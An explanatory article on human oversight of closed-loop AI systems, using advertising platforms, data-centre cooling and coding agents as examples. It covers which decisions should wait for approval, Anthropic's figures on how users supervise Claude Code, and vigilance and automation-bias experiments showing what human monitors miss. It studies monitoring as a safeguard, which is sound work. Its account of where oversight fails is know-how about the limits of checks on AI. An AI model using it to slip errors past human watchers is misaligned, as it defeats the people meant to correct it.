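# Human oversight of closed-loop AI systems: which decisions should wait for a person, and what monitoring can catch

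## What a closed-loop platform does, and how to list its decisions

A closed-loop platform measures results, chooses and makes a change, then measures again, without a person reviewing each change. Companies use such platforms to buy advertising, set prices and run infrastructure such as data-centre cooling. Oversight of a platform means watching how it behaves in order to reduce harm, with the power to correct, limit or stop it. People can be more or less involved in the platform's decisions. One person may approve each action before it takes effect, another may watch actions go ahead and step in when something looks wrong, and another may only set limits and review the totals.

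These arrangements require very different amounts of attention. Whoever runs the platform has to choose which decisions should wait for a person and judge realistically what monitoring can catch among the rest. Both tasks start from a list of what the platform decides. This list can be hard to make because some of the most important entries are settings that someone changes once a year.

### The loop in four steps

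The four steps are measure, evaluate, choose and act. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a loop with a single purpose, cooling Google's data centres with less energy. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors (measure). Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use (evaluate). The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints (choose). It then sends instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints and carries them out (act).

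An advertising platform follows the same steps. It counts clicks and orders, works out which campaigns bring in orders at the lowest cost, chooses new bids and budgets, and applies them. The next round of measurement includes the effects of those changes. If the platform stops showing ads to people under 30, for example, it soon has no fresh data on them, and its own records can't show whether dropping them was a mistake.

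A system that only recommends stops after the third step. Google used one in its data centres from 2016, and operators vetted each recommendation and implemented it by hand. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators wanted this to change because implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The 2018 system acted directly. Operators could still switch it off, and software checked every instruction twice, but automating the manual work had also removed the human vetting of each change.

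In advertising, a single setting can turn a recommender into a closed loop. Google Ads recommends changes to advertisers, and *About applying recommendations automatically* explains how to have chosen kinds applied without approving each one. Some are small, such as removing redundant keywords. Others change what the system aims at or how it measures results, such as adjusting the target cost per acquisition, adding store visits as a default goal for the whole account, or upgrading conversion tracking. (A conversion is any event the advertiser counts as a success, usually an order.) Google leaves budget increases out of the feature. Advertisers can view a history of past changes and a queue of coming ones, and can dismiss any change in the queue. If an advertiser never opens the queue, the system runs as a closed loop.

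### What the main advertising platforms automate in late 2026

Google's most automated product is Performance Max, a campaign type that places ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other channels. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the company's AI handles bidding, budget optimisation, audiences, the ads themselves and attribution, which means crediting an order to the ads that led to it. The advertiser supplies a budget, business goals and the conversions to measure. Because attribution is automated too, Google's software both places the ads and works out how much credit they get.

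AI Max is a set of features that advertisers can add to ordinary search campaigns. Google describes three main ones. Search term matching shows ads on searches beyond the advertiser's own keywords. Text customization generates headlines and descriptions. Final URL expansion picks the page on the advertiser's website where a click lands. Turning on AI Max turns on all three, though the advertiser can switch each one off. Advertisers can remove generated text but can't edit it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews* reports that they can preview up to 10 sample headlines and descriptions beforehand, which show the general style but not every ad that will run.

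Some advertisers got AI Max without choosing it. Ervin (2026), in *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max*, announced for Google that campaigns with either of two older settings would switch automatically from September 2026, with a third group following in February 2027. PPC Land's *Google blocks new broad match settings before September 1 AI Max migration* (2026) reports that campaigns that had opted only into generated text received search term matching as well. Google spread the switch over the month, so a campaign unchanged on 2 September could still change on 24 September. Only a timestamp in the campaign's data shows exactly when it switched.

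Meta's equivalent is Advantage+. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign counts as Advantage+ only when Meta's software manages budget, audience and placement together. If the advertiser excludes one placement, the campaign's overall Advantage+ status reads "disabled". Mahon (2025), in *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App*, described full Advantage+ status to developers as "an optimal level of automation", which suggests which way the defaults push. Advertisers can still cap their bids or their cost per result, but Meta recommends setting no cap. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Advantage+* that most of what an advertiser enters about the audience becomes a suggestion, and only location and minimum age remain as practical hard limits.

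Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described something close to this to investors in 2024. According to Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’*, he expected advertisers to eventually supply a business objective and a budget and leave the rest to Meta. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* reports that Meta now scores more than a billion ads per second, so a person can't be involved at each step.

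### A shop with ten campaigns

In a smaller, invented example, an online shop spends $10,000 a day, split equally among 10 advertising campaigns, and pays $1 a click. Each campaign gets 1,000 clicks a day, and 2% of them become orders. That is 20 orders a day per campaign and 200 in total, at an advertising cost of $50 per order.

The shop's platform resets every campaign's bid hourly, making 240 changes a day. It moves budget between campaigns once a day and rewrites the ads once a week. It can also propose new audiences, changes to product prices, a new definition of a conversion and a higher spending cap. Google sets bids more often than the platform in this example, in real time for each auction.

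### Listing the decisions

The shop's platform makes 87,600 bid changes a year, so a useful list has one row for each type of decision. Each row records what changes, how often, how much money or how many people the change affects, whether the shop can undo it, and which measurement would reveal a mistake.

| What changes | How often | What it touches | Can the shop undo it? | What would reveal a mistake |
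|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for one campaign | Hourly (240 a day in all) | About $42 and 42 clicks before the next reset | Yes, with a new bid; the money stays spent | Cost per click; spending per hour |
| Budget split between campaigns | Daily | Up to $10,000 of that day's spending | Yes, the next day; the money stays spent | Orders and cost per order across all ten campaigns |
| Ad text | Weekly | About 7,000 clicks per campaign before the next rewrite | The text, yes; what people have already read, no | Comparing the text with the product; complaints and refunds |
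| Audience | When the platform proposes it | Who sees the ads; $1,000 a day per campaign | Yes, from then on | Age and location of the people reached; orders within each group |
| Product price | When the platform proposes it | Every buyer of the product, including people who never saw an ad | The price, yes; orders already taken, with difficulty | Profit per order; comparison with the shop's price list |
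| Definition of a conversion (the goal) | Rarely | Every later bid and budget move: $10,000 a day | The setting, yes; the spending it has already directed, no | Paid orders in the shop's own accounts |
| Order tracking (the data) | Whenever someone edits the website or the tracking code | Every later bid and budget move: $10,000 a day | For future counts; for past ones only if the shop has its own records | The platform's order count beside the shop's order book |
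| Spending cap (the limit) | Rarely | The gap between the old cap and the new one, every day | Yes; the money stays spent | Total daily spending on the platform's invoice |
| Default settings of the platform | When the provider decides | Every campaign with the affected feature | Often, by switching the feature off | Current settings beside a saved copy |

People forget the last four rows, which alter the loop itself and seldom show up in a day's activity. A change log covers only what the platform has done, so finding out what it can do means going through its settings and permissions. The ability to propose a higher spending cap may appear there for months before the platform first uses it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You* recommends checking campaign by campaign, since two campaigns that both show AI Max as enabled can have quite different features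 running. The provider's own changes, such as the September migration, also belong on the list, even though neither the shop nor the optimiser makes them.

The amounts in the third column assume an ordinary day, which understates the risk in the bid row. One advertiser told Marketing Brew in 2024 that a Meta campaign which had been spending roughly $280 an hour spent $6,000 in a single hour, about 21 times the normal rate. The same jump in one of the shop's campaigns would raise an hour's spending from $42 to nearly $900, almost the campaign's whole daily budget, before the next hourly reset. So the column should also show the most that could go out before something stops it. If the shop doesn't know what would stop it, that is worth recording too.

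The shop can reverse almost any setting with a click, but it often can't reverse the effects, so people tend to say too quickly that a decision can be undone. The effects also differ in kind. The shop can easily absorb a wasted $42, but a false claim about a product has already reached customers who may have bought because of it.

Filling in the last column takes the most thought, because the measurement has to come from a source the decision didn't change. For example, the shop can't check a new definition of a conversion by counting conversions. It needs a figure that means the same thing before and after the change, such as paid orders in its own books.

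### Bad actions, bad data and bad goals

A loop can go wrong because it takes a bad action, because it works from bad data, or because it pursues a bad goal.

A bad action is a wrong change made with the right goal and accurate records. The $6,000 hour looks like one of these. Another buyer told Marketing Brew that Meta's tools had suddenly moved a fashion brand's ads from younger people, mostly on Instagram, to people over 65, mostly on Facebook. Few of the older people bought anything, and he estimated the loss in the high five figures. He never found out whether the move was a bug or intended. These are the buyers' own accounts, and Meta replied that its system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers, so they show that such failures happen but are weak evidence of how often. The companies' own documentation describes more routine failures. Google warns that when AI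 Max picks a landing page, the new address can clash with the advertiser's tracking template (the rule that adds tracking information to a web address) and produce a "page not found" error. If that happened to one of the shop's campaigns, it would keep paying for 1,000 clicks a day and get none of the usual 20 orders.

Bad data is harder for an observer to detect, because every step of the loop still works as designed. GoogleWatchBlog's *SEA im KI-Zeitalter* (2026), a German overview of search advertising, lists double-counted conversions among the typical weak points. Suppose one of the shop's campaigns brings in 12 orders a day instead of the usual 20, and a fault in the tracking code counts each of them twice. The platform records 24 orders, ranks the campaign above the other nine, and moves $1,000 a day to it from an ordinary campaign. If the extra clicks convert at the campaign's existing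 rate, the platform reports four more orders a day while the shop ships eight fewer. A reviewer who saw only the platform's figures would probably approve the move.

If the goal is bad, the platform accurately counts the wrong thing. Say the shop accepts a proposal to treat newsletter sign-ups as conversions, and 50 of a campaign's 1,000 daily clicks lead to a sign-up. Reported conversions rise from 20 to 70 and the cost per conversion falls from $50 to about $14, but the shop hasn't sold anything extra. From then on the platform will bid for people who are likely to sign up for newsletters. Search Engine Journal describes a milder form of this problem in businesses that advertise for enquiries, where a landing page can bring in more leads while attracting more people who will never qualify as customers. The advertiser will struggle to see this without sales data.

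Advertisers sometimes have good reasons to aim at a stand-in for sales. Sobrado (2026), in *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads*, was launching a new product with hardly any buyers, and Meta says a group of ads needs about 50 events a week to get through its learning phase. He advises giving money values to earlier steps, such as visiting the site or creating an account, then gradually shifting those values towards purchases. The shop doesn't need to do this now, because each of its campaigns brings in 140 orders a week. But it may have needed to in its first month, and a sign-up goal set then would keep directing $10,000 a day until someone remembered to change it.

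## Oversight and actioning: two different jobs

An outdated goal can stay in place for months at a shop where people work with the advertising platform every day. They may all be handling individual changes, while nobody has the job of asking whether the goal still makes sense. Here, actioning means making, editing or releasing individual changes, as distinct from oversight. One person can do both, and her job title may not show which takes up most of her time.

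### In, on and over the loop

A person who approves each action before it takes effect is "in the loop". A person who watches actions go ahead and may step in is monitoring, or "on the loop". A person who only sets goals and limits and reviews totals is limit-setting, or "over the loop".

People use these labels loosely, so it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the only employee who supervises the shop's bids is ill for a day. Under approval, all ten bids stay where they were. Under monitoring, the platform makes its usual 240 changes and nobody sees them. Under limit-setting, it also makes 240 changes, but her absence matters little because she wouldn't have checked each one anyway and the spending cap still applies.

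The older scales of automation come from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A computer could briefly run an arm alone, for example to unscrew a nut, while the operator watched and could take over or give it new instructions. Sheridan and Verplank are best known for their scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it tells the person what it's about to do, in time for her to stop it. At higher levels, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the highest it decides whether to report at all.

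A single ladder of automation levels gives one number to a system whose parts may be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions that a designer can automate independently: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. These correspond closely to measure, evaluate, choose and act. Google's 2016 data-centre system automated only the first three. If the shop requires approval for budget moves, the platform still does all four, but it has to wait for a person between choosing and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new work coordinating with the machine.

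*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an AI agent (software that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages): operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. By the same reasoning, if the optimiser improves, the shop still has to decide whether to keep approving the optimiser's budget moves.

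All of these scales describe how the machine and the person share the work, but they are little help in judging whether the person prevents any harm. An employee who approves 240 bid changes a day without reading them gets the same rating as one who reads every line.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it, which excludes an employee who happens to have the dashboard open. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a long record of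 approvals isn't evidence that the oversight works.

The paper's framework has two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer, along with their own tools, rules and resources. In one of the paper's examples, the task layer includes an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans and a radiologist who uses its output to make a diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's accuracy. At the shop, the platform and whoever releases its changes are in the task layer, and the oversight layer may be empty.

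Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of work:

- **Real-time oversight** stops, changes or overrides single outputs before they cause harm. At the shop, someone might block an ad that makes a false claim.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. Someone at the shop might compare a month of the platform's order counts with the order book and repair the tracking.
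- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. Someone might find that an audience setting breaks an advertising rule and require the marketing team to change it.

Problems found in one job can be referred to the other. For example, a person who blocks the same false claim three weeks in a row can report it to whoever can change the instructions for writing ads.

The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025, and its authors tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helps an organisation write down who does what, but it doesn't measure how well they do it. In the hiring example, writing down these roles showed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

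### Why releasing changes is production work

Suppose the shop's platform can't apply its daily budget split until a marketing assistant releases it. If she is late, the campaigns run on yesterday's split. Her boss judges her by orders and cost per order, the same figures the platform is set up to improve. Each morning she decides whether that day's split looks likely to bring in orders. An overseer would have to decide whether the platform should keep moving money based on these figures.

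The two jobs can lead to different decisions about the same change. In the double-counting example, the assistant sees 24 orders for one campaign, 20 for each of the others, and a proposal to move $1,000 a day to the first. On those figures she should release it, and her own results will seem to improve when she does. An overseer with access to the order book could find that the campaign really had only 12 orders and stop budget moves until someone repairs the tracking. The assistant may be just as clever and careful, but her job gives her no reason to check the order book, and her deadline discourages it.

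Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the things that undermine oversight. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The assistant could easily end up in that position. If the shop later discovers the double counting, the log will show that she approved every move.

However, separating the two jobs can leave people less able to take over when the automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people took part in simulations of a complex control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While it worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the chosen option, but being removed from that part of the task made their recovery worse when it failed. An overseer who hasn't set a bid for a year may likewise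 struggle to run ten campaigns by hand when the platform breaks.

The experiment was small and artificial, and there is some doubt about how far such results carry over. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Still, the loss of practice is a plausible risk. The shop could deal with it by having the overseer run a campaign by hand now and then, without requiring her to release every change.

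### When approval is also oversight

Someone who can refuse a change before it takes effect is very well placed to prevent harm. She seems to be doing a kind of oversight, and Gaube and colleagues' definition of real-time oversight plainly covers her when she stops a harmful output. For some changes, such as an ad that makes a false claim, she may be the only useful safeguard, because a weekly review would come too late.

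So approval can be oversight as well as production, but only if the approver has enough time, the right information and the authority to refuse, and is not penalized for refusing. These conditions largely follow the requirements that Gaube and colleagues set for monitoring and intervention.

The platform rewrites the ads for ten campaigns once a week. At 20 minutes per campaign, checking them would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking the 240 daily bid changes at a minute each would take four hours a day, including weekends, and the changes arrive through the night.

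An approver needs whatever information could show that a change is wrong. To check an ad, for example, she needs the facts about the product. She can't use a forecast of how many people will click to judge whether the ad's claim is true.

Authority means that her refusal holds. If the platform can keep resubmitting the same text until a tired colleague accepts it, she can only delay the ad. If her manager routinely overrules her when sales are slow, she is only giving advice.

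A penalty can be informal. If every refusal leaves a campaign without fresh ads, and the lost orders count against her own sales target, she is penalized only when she refuses. The shop could remove that pressure by leaving the campaign out of her figures while she waits for a corrected version, or by giving the check to someone without a sales target.

When all four conditions hold, the employee who checks the ten ads is doing oversight, even though she also keeps production moving. If any condition is missing, her check may still be useful, for instance to tidy up the wording, but the shop shouldn't count it as a safeguard. Even together, the conditions only give her a fair chance of noticing an error. It takes experiments to measure how often approvers notice errors, and some laws have their own tests of whether a person's involvement is meaningful.

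### Four borderline cases

With a **ten-minute veto window**, the platform announces each change and carries it out unless someone objects within ten minutes. Although a person can stop a change beforehand, this is monitoring rather than approval, because silence counts as a yes. Its value depends on whether someone sees the announcement in time. If an employee checks her messages once an hour, and announcements arrive at random times, she will see about one in six before the window closes. For the daily budget move, the shop could fix this by scheduling the announcement for a time when she is at her desk. That would not work for bids, because ten changes would arrive together every hour, day and night, leaving her a minute for each.

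No one at the shop is more involved or knows the campaigns better than the analyst who edits bids all day. But most of her work is actioning, because she is trying to get more orders from the same money. Her edits also affect the platform's next round of measurement, so the results soon mix her decisions with the platform's, and she may struggle to tell which caused a bad week. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold a role in both layers, and the analyst would make a knowledgeable overseer if the shop explicitly gave her the task, set aside time for it and let her pause the platform. Otherwise, the shop is relying on her to notice problems while she concentrates on something else.

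**A manager who sees only a weekly total** approves nothing and may not know what a bid is. She can still be an overseer, because systemic oversight often works on figures collected over days or weeks. Whether she is one depends on where her total comes from and what she can do about it. After the double-counted campaign receives its extra $1,000 a day, the platform's weekly count rises by 28 orders, while the shop's real orders fall by 56. She will be pleased if she gets the platform's figure. The order book's figure would give her a reason to investigate, although the drop is only about 4% and she might put it down to a slow week. If she can also lower the spending cap or stop the platform, she is setting limits, but she has very little control if she can only ask the analyst for an explanation.

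An automated checker can approve actions on a person's behalf in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, where an agent's user may be a person or another AI system. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity that technology may support, which makes the checker a tool, though possibly a very good one. If it rejects every bid above a fixed maximum, and the optimiser can't change it, it is a hard limit that works at any hour. But if it relies on the platform's own order counts, it will pass the double-counted campaign for the same reason the assistant did.

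The person named on the approvals has the separate job of overseeing the checker. She needs to see what it lets through and be able to switch it off. If she accepted its rules in January and never looked again, the log could contain 87,600 approvals in her name by the end of the year, all based on that one decision.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Little evidence exists about how people move between these arrangements in ordinary work. Some of the best comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other companies' use of its models. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750.

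More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to monitoring, in which people let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same result less favourably, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

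An interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in others the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

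The comparison by experience has another weakness. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

Anthropic can't follow whole sessions for its other customers, so it examined nearly a million individual tool calls, which are single actions by the agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was, so the 73% is probably too high.

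The 0.8% needs care for different reasons. The sample gives extra weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, which people can usually undo. Anthropic also judged each call separately, so it could have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that added up to something permanent. Most of the shop's bid changes would probably count as reversible by this method, even though the shop couldn't recover the money already spent. And 0.8% can still be a lot of actions. It would be about 700 of the shop's 87,600 yearly bid changes.

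All of this comes from one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can test code before they release it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to find. The shop can't test a budget move in the same way, and has to spend the money to see the result. Habits may also have changed since. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

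Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the usage figures do suggest that many people would try to avoid such a rule. The figures can't show whether those people are any safer when they monitor the agent instead, because Anthropic counted only how often users stepped in, not which of the agent's actions were wrong or how many of those the users noticed.

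## What people catch when they only watch

Researchers can measure how many errors people notice only if they know which actions were wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with simulated radar screens and cockpits. They measure the detection rate (the share of wrong actions a person notices) and sometimes the detection delay (how long the person takes to notice them).

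### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case against relying on a human watcher is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controllers did most of the work. She argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are mainly watching for failures and taking over when one happens, and automation makes people worse at both.

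Bainbridge gave several reasons why people struggle to monitor an automated process and take over from it. People can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators build up by controlling it. Skills fade without practice, so the person who takes over is rusty just when something unusual is happening. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have trouble telling when it has made a poor one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

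She also warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a broken landing page cuts one of the shop's campaigns from 20 orders a day to none. The platform moves that campaign's $1,000 to the other nine, and if the extra clicks convert at the usual 2%, the total soon returns to 200 orders a day. Anyone watching only the total would see a brief dip, even though one product is no longer advertised.

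### How attention declines during a watch

The half-hour limit comes from research that began with British airmen in the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on tank crews and similar teams, describes how the airmen missed more German submarines on airborne radar the longer they watched, despite good training and an obvious reason to try hard.

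Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. His participants watched a plain clock face whose hand moved one step a second. About 12 times in each half hour, the hand jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. Their accuracy had fallen by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

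Bainbridge was right that attention suffers, but "can't" is too strong, because Mackworth's participants still noticed most of the jumps at the end. The decline also depends on the task. In several experiments with complicated displays, where a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 places, people watched for hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout.

A watcher can miss an error because she can't tell it from a normal event, or because she notices something odd but decides not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two causes by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. In many vigilance experiments, both counts fall during the session, and the analysis shows that people can still tell signals from normal events but want stronger evidence before they respond. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that they may be forming a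 more realistic idea of how rare the signals are.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the watcher scores each change by how suspicious it looks. Sound changes score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. She objects to any change that scores above her threshold. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold is 1 + ½ ln(k), where k is the number of sound changes for each wrong one.

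When one change in 10 is wrong, k is 9, the best threshold is about 2.1, and she catches 46% of the errors. When one in 100 is wrong, the threshold rises to 3.3 and she catches 10%. She is just as able and careful in both cases, but when errors are this rare, most changes that look odd are fine. She is right to let them through if the two mistakes are equally bad.

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold drops back to about 2.1 even when only one change in 100 is wrong. She would then catch about four of the ten errors in every 1,000 changes and raise 16 false alarms. A boss who complains about each false alarm will push the threshold up again.

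People also detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when they watch more events, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. A live feed of all 240 daily bid changes might therefore make the shop's watcher worse at noticing the few that matter. People who first practised with frequent signals did better later, even once signals had become rare, which is one argument for planting known errors among the real ones.

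### What people miss when the automation usually works

Mackworth's participants only watched, without help from a machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied a task closer to modern monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice any it missed.

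For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, while for others it switched between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the routine's failures, which the researchers called complacency. The constancy caused this, not the level of reliability alone, since the constant group included people whose routine was consistently unreliable.

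They also tested people whose only task was monitoring, and those people noticed failures very efficiently. Changes in reliability made no difference. The problem seems to arise when a person with several jobs learns that one of them needs little attention and focuses on the others. This is a concern for the shop, because its analyst also has to write ads and answer a manager, and its platform behaves much the same from one day to the next.

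Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives exact figures for an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, lasting a little over an hour in total. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed a marker on a map. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could miss events and that the gauges and the map were always right.

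Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, a detection rate of 59%. (The report's discussion gives 65%, which doesn't match that average.) Students without the aid missed only 0.18 on average, a rate of 97%. The events were plainly visible, and the aided students missed them because they were relying on the aid to announce them. Missing a problem because the system raised no alert is one of two forms of automation bias, and the other is accepting an automated output despite available evidence against it.

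The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more events, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions missed fewer. These correlations come from 39 students who answered the questions after the flights, so they are only weak evidence about the cause. The two groups did about equally well on the joystick task, so any attention the aid freed up didn't go there.

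Adding a second watcher did not significantly reduce missed events in Skitka's study of 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Across all the one- and two-person crews, the average was 1.85 missed events out of six, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Perhaps each relied on the other, or both relied on the aid.

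Training didn't reduce the number of missed events either. The experimenters told some students to check every instruction from the aid and taught others about automation bias and how to avoid it. The second group followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. Checking the aid's announcements doesn't help a person notice an event that the aid fails to announce. The result gives some reason to doubt that a training course would make the shop's employees better monitors, but Bainbridge had in mind practice at running the process, which this experiment didn't test.

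### Losing track and taking over

Gaube and colleagues distinguish two tasks for an overseer, error detection and handover. In error detection, she identifies bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. In handover, she takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Handover requires situation awareness, meaning she must know what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next.

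Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied handover by giving people an expert system (software that applies stored rules to reach decisions) for a navigation task. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People lost less situation awareness when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely occurred because people went from actively working things out to passively following what the system did.

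At the shop, an analyst who sets a bid has to look up last week's cost per click, judge what the campaign can afford, and find out the next day whether she was right, which keeps her knowledge of the campaign current. If the platform sets the bid, she can see the same numbers but doesn't have to work anything out, so she tends to remember less of them. When the platform fails on a Friday afternoon, she has to reconstruct what it was doing and why before she can choose ten sensible bids of her own.

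In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). More automation went with better performance while the automation worked, with an average of 0.51 over 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance, with an average of −0.34 over nine experiments. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, but the results were mixed, and it rose in two experiments.

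Breakdowns seemed to do the most damage when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, the step that separates a closed-loop platform from a dashboard. The average there, −0.90, appears to rest on only two experiments, so it is much less reliable than it looks.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of this evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. They picked out the four experiments with other participants, including air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and added an unpublished one of their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation improved routine performance in one of the five, worsened it in another and made no difference in three. The nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with more automation. Only the experiment with air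 traffic controllers measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

This weakens the claim that automation generally leaves professionals less able to cope, but it doesn't show that they cope well. One experiment on takeover is very little evidence. Professionals may do better because they have years of manual practice, in which case their advantage would shrink as people who had only ever watched automated systems joined the profession. Bainbridge predicted this, but experiments that last an hour or two can't test it or show whether skills fade over months.

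### Why a badly watched system can still do less harm

As a system improves, it makes fewer errors, but people catch a smaller share of them. Harm falls only if the number of errors drops faster than the share people miss rises. In the example with suspicion scores, when one change in 10 was wrong, the watcher caught 46% of the errors and missed 54 per 1,000 changes. When one in 100 was wrong, she caught only 10% but missed nine per 1,000 changes.

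Skitka's first experiment shows the same trade with real people. The aid caused some mistakes and prevented more:

| What the aid did | Events | Average mistakes with the aid | Average mistakes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| All events | 100 | 11.3 | 16.3 |

Students without an aid scored zero by definition, because they had no wrong instruction to follow. On the six unannounced events, pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. Neither rule favoured the aided students, yet they made about 30% fewer mistakes overall. Someone who looked only at the six unannounced events would have concluded that the aid did serious harm.

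But counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the shop's platform makes 100 wrong bids a month, each wasting $10, and an update removes 90 of them, saving $900 a month. The analyst used to open the dashboard because of those bids, so she now looks less often. If the double-counting fault from the earlier example then goes unnoticed for ten days longer, the shop loses 80 orders, which would cost $4,000 to replace at $50 each. The shop is worse off that month even though the platform makes far fewer errors.

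Total harm falls when the better system removes expensive errors as well as cheap ones, or when something other than the watcher's attention limits how long expensive errors last. A low detection rate is therefore a reason not to use a watcher as the main protection against rare, costly faults, but it is not a reason to go back to setting bids by hand.

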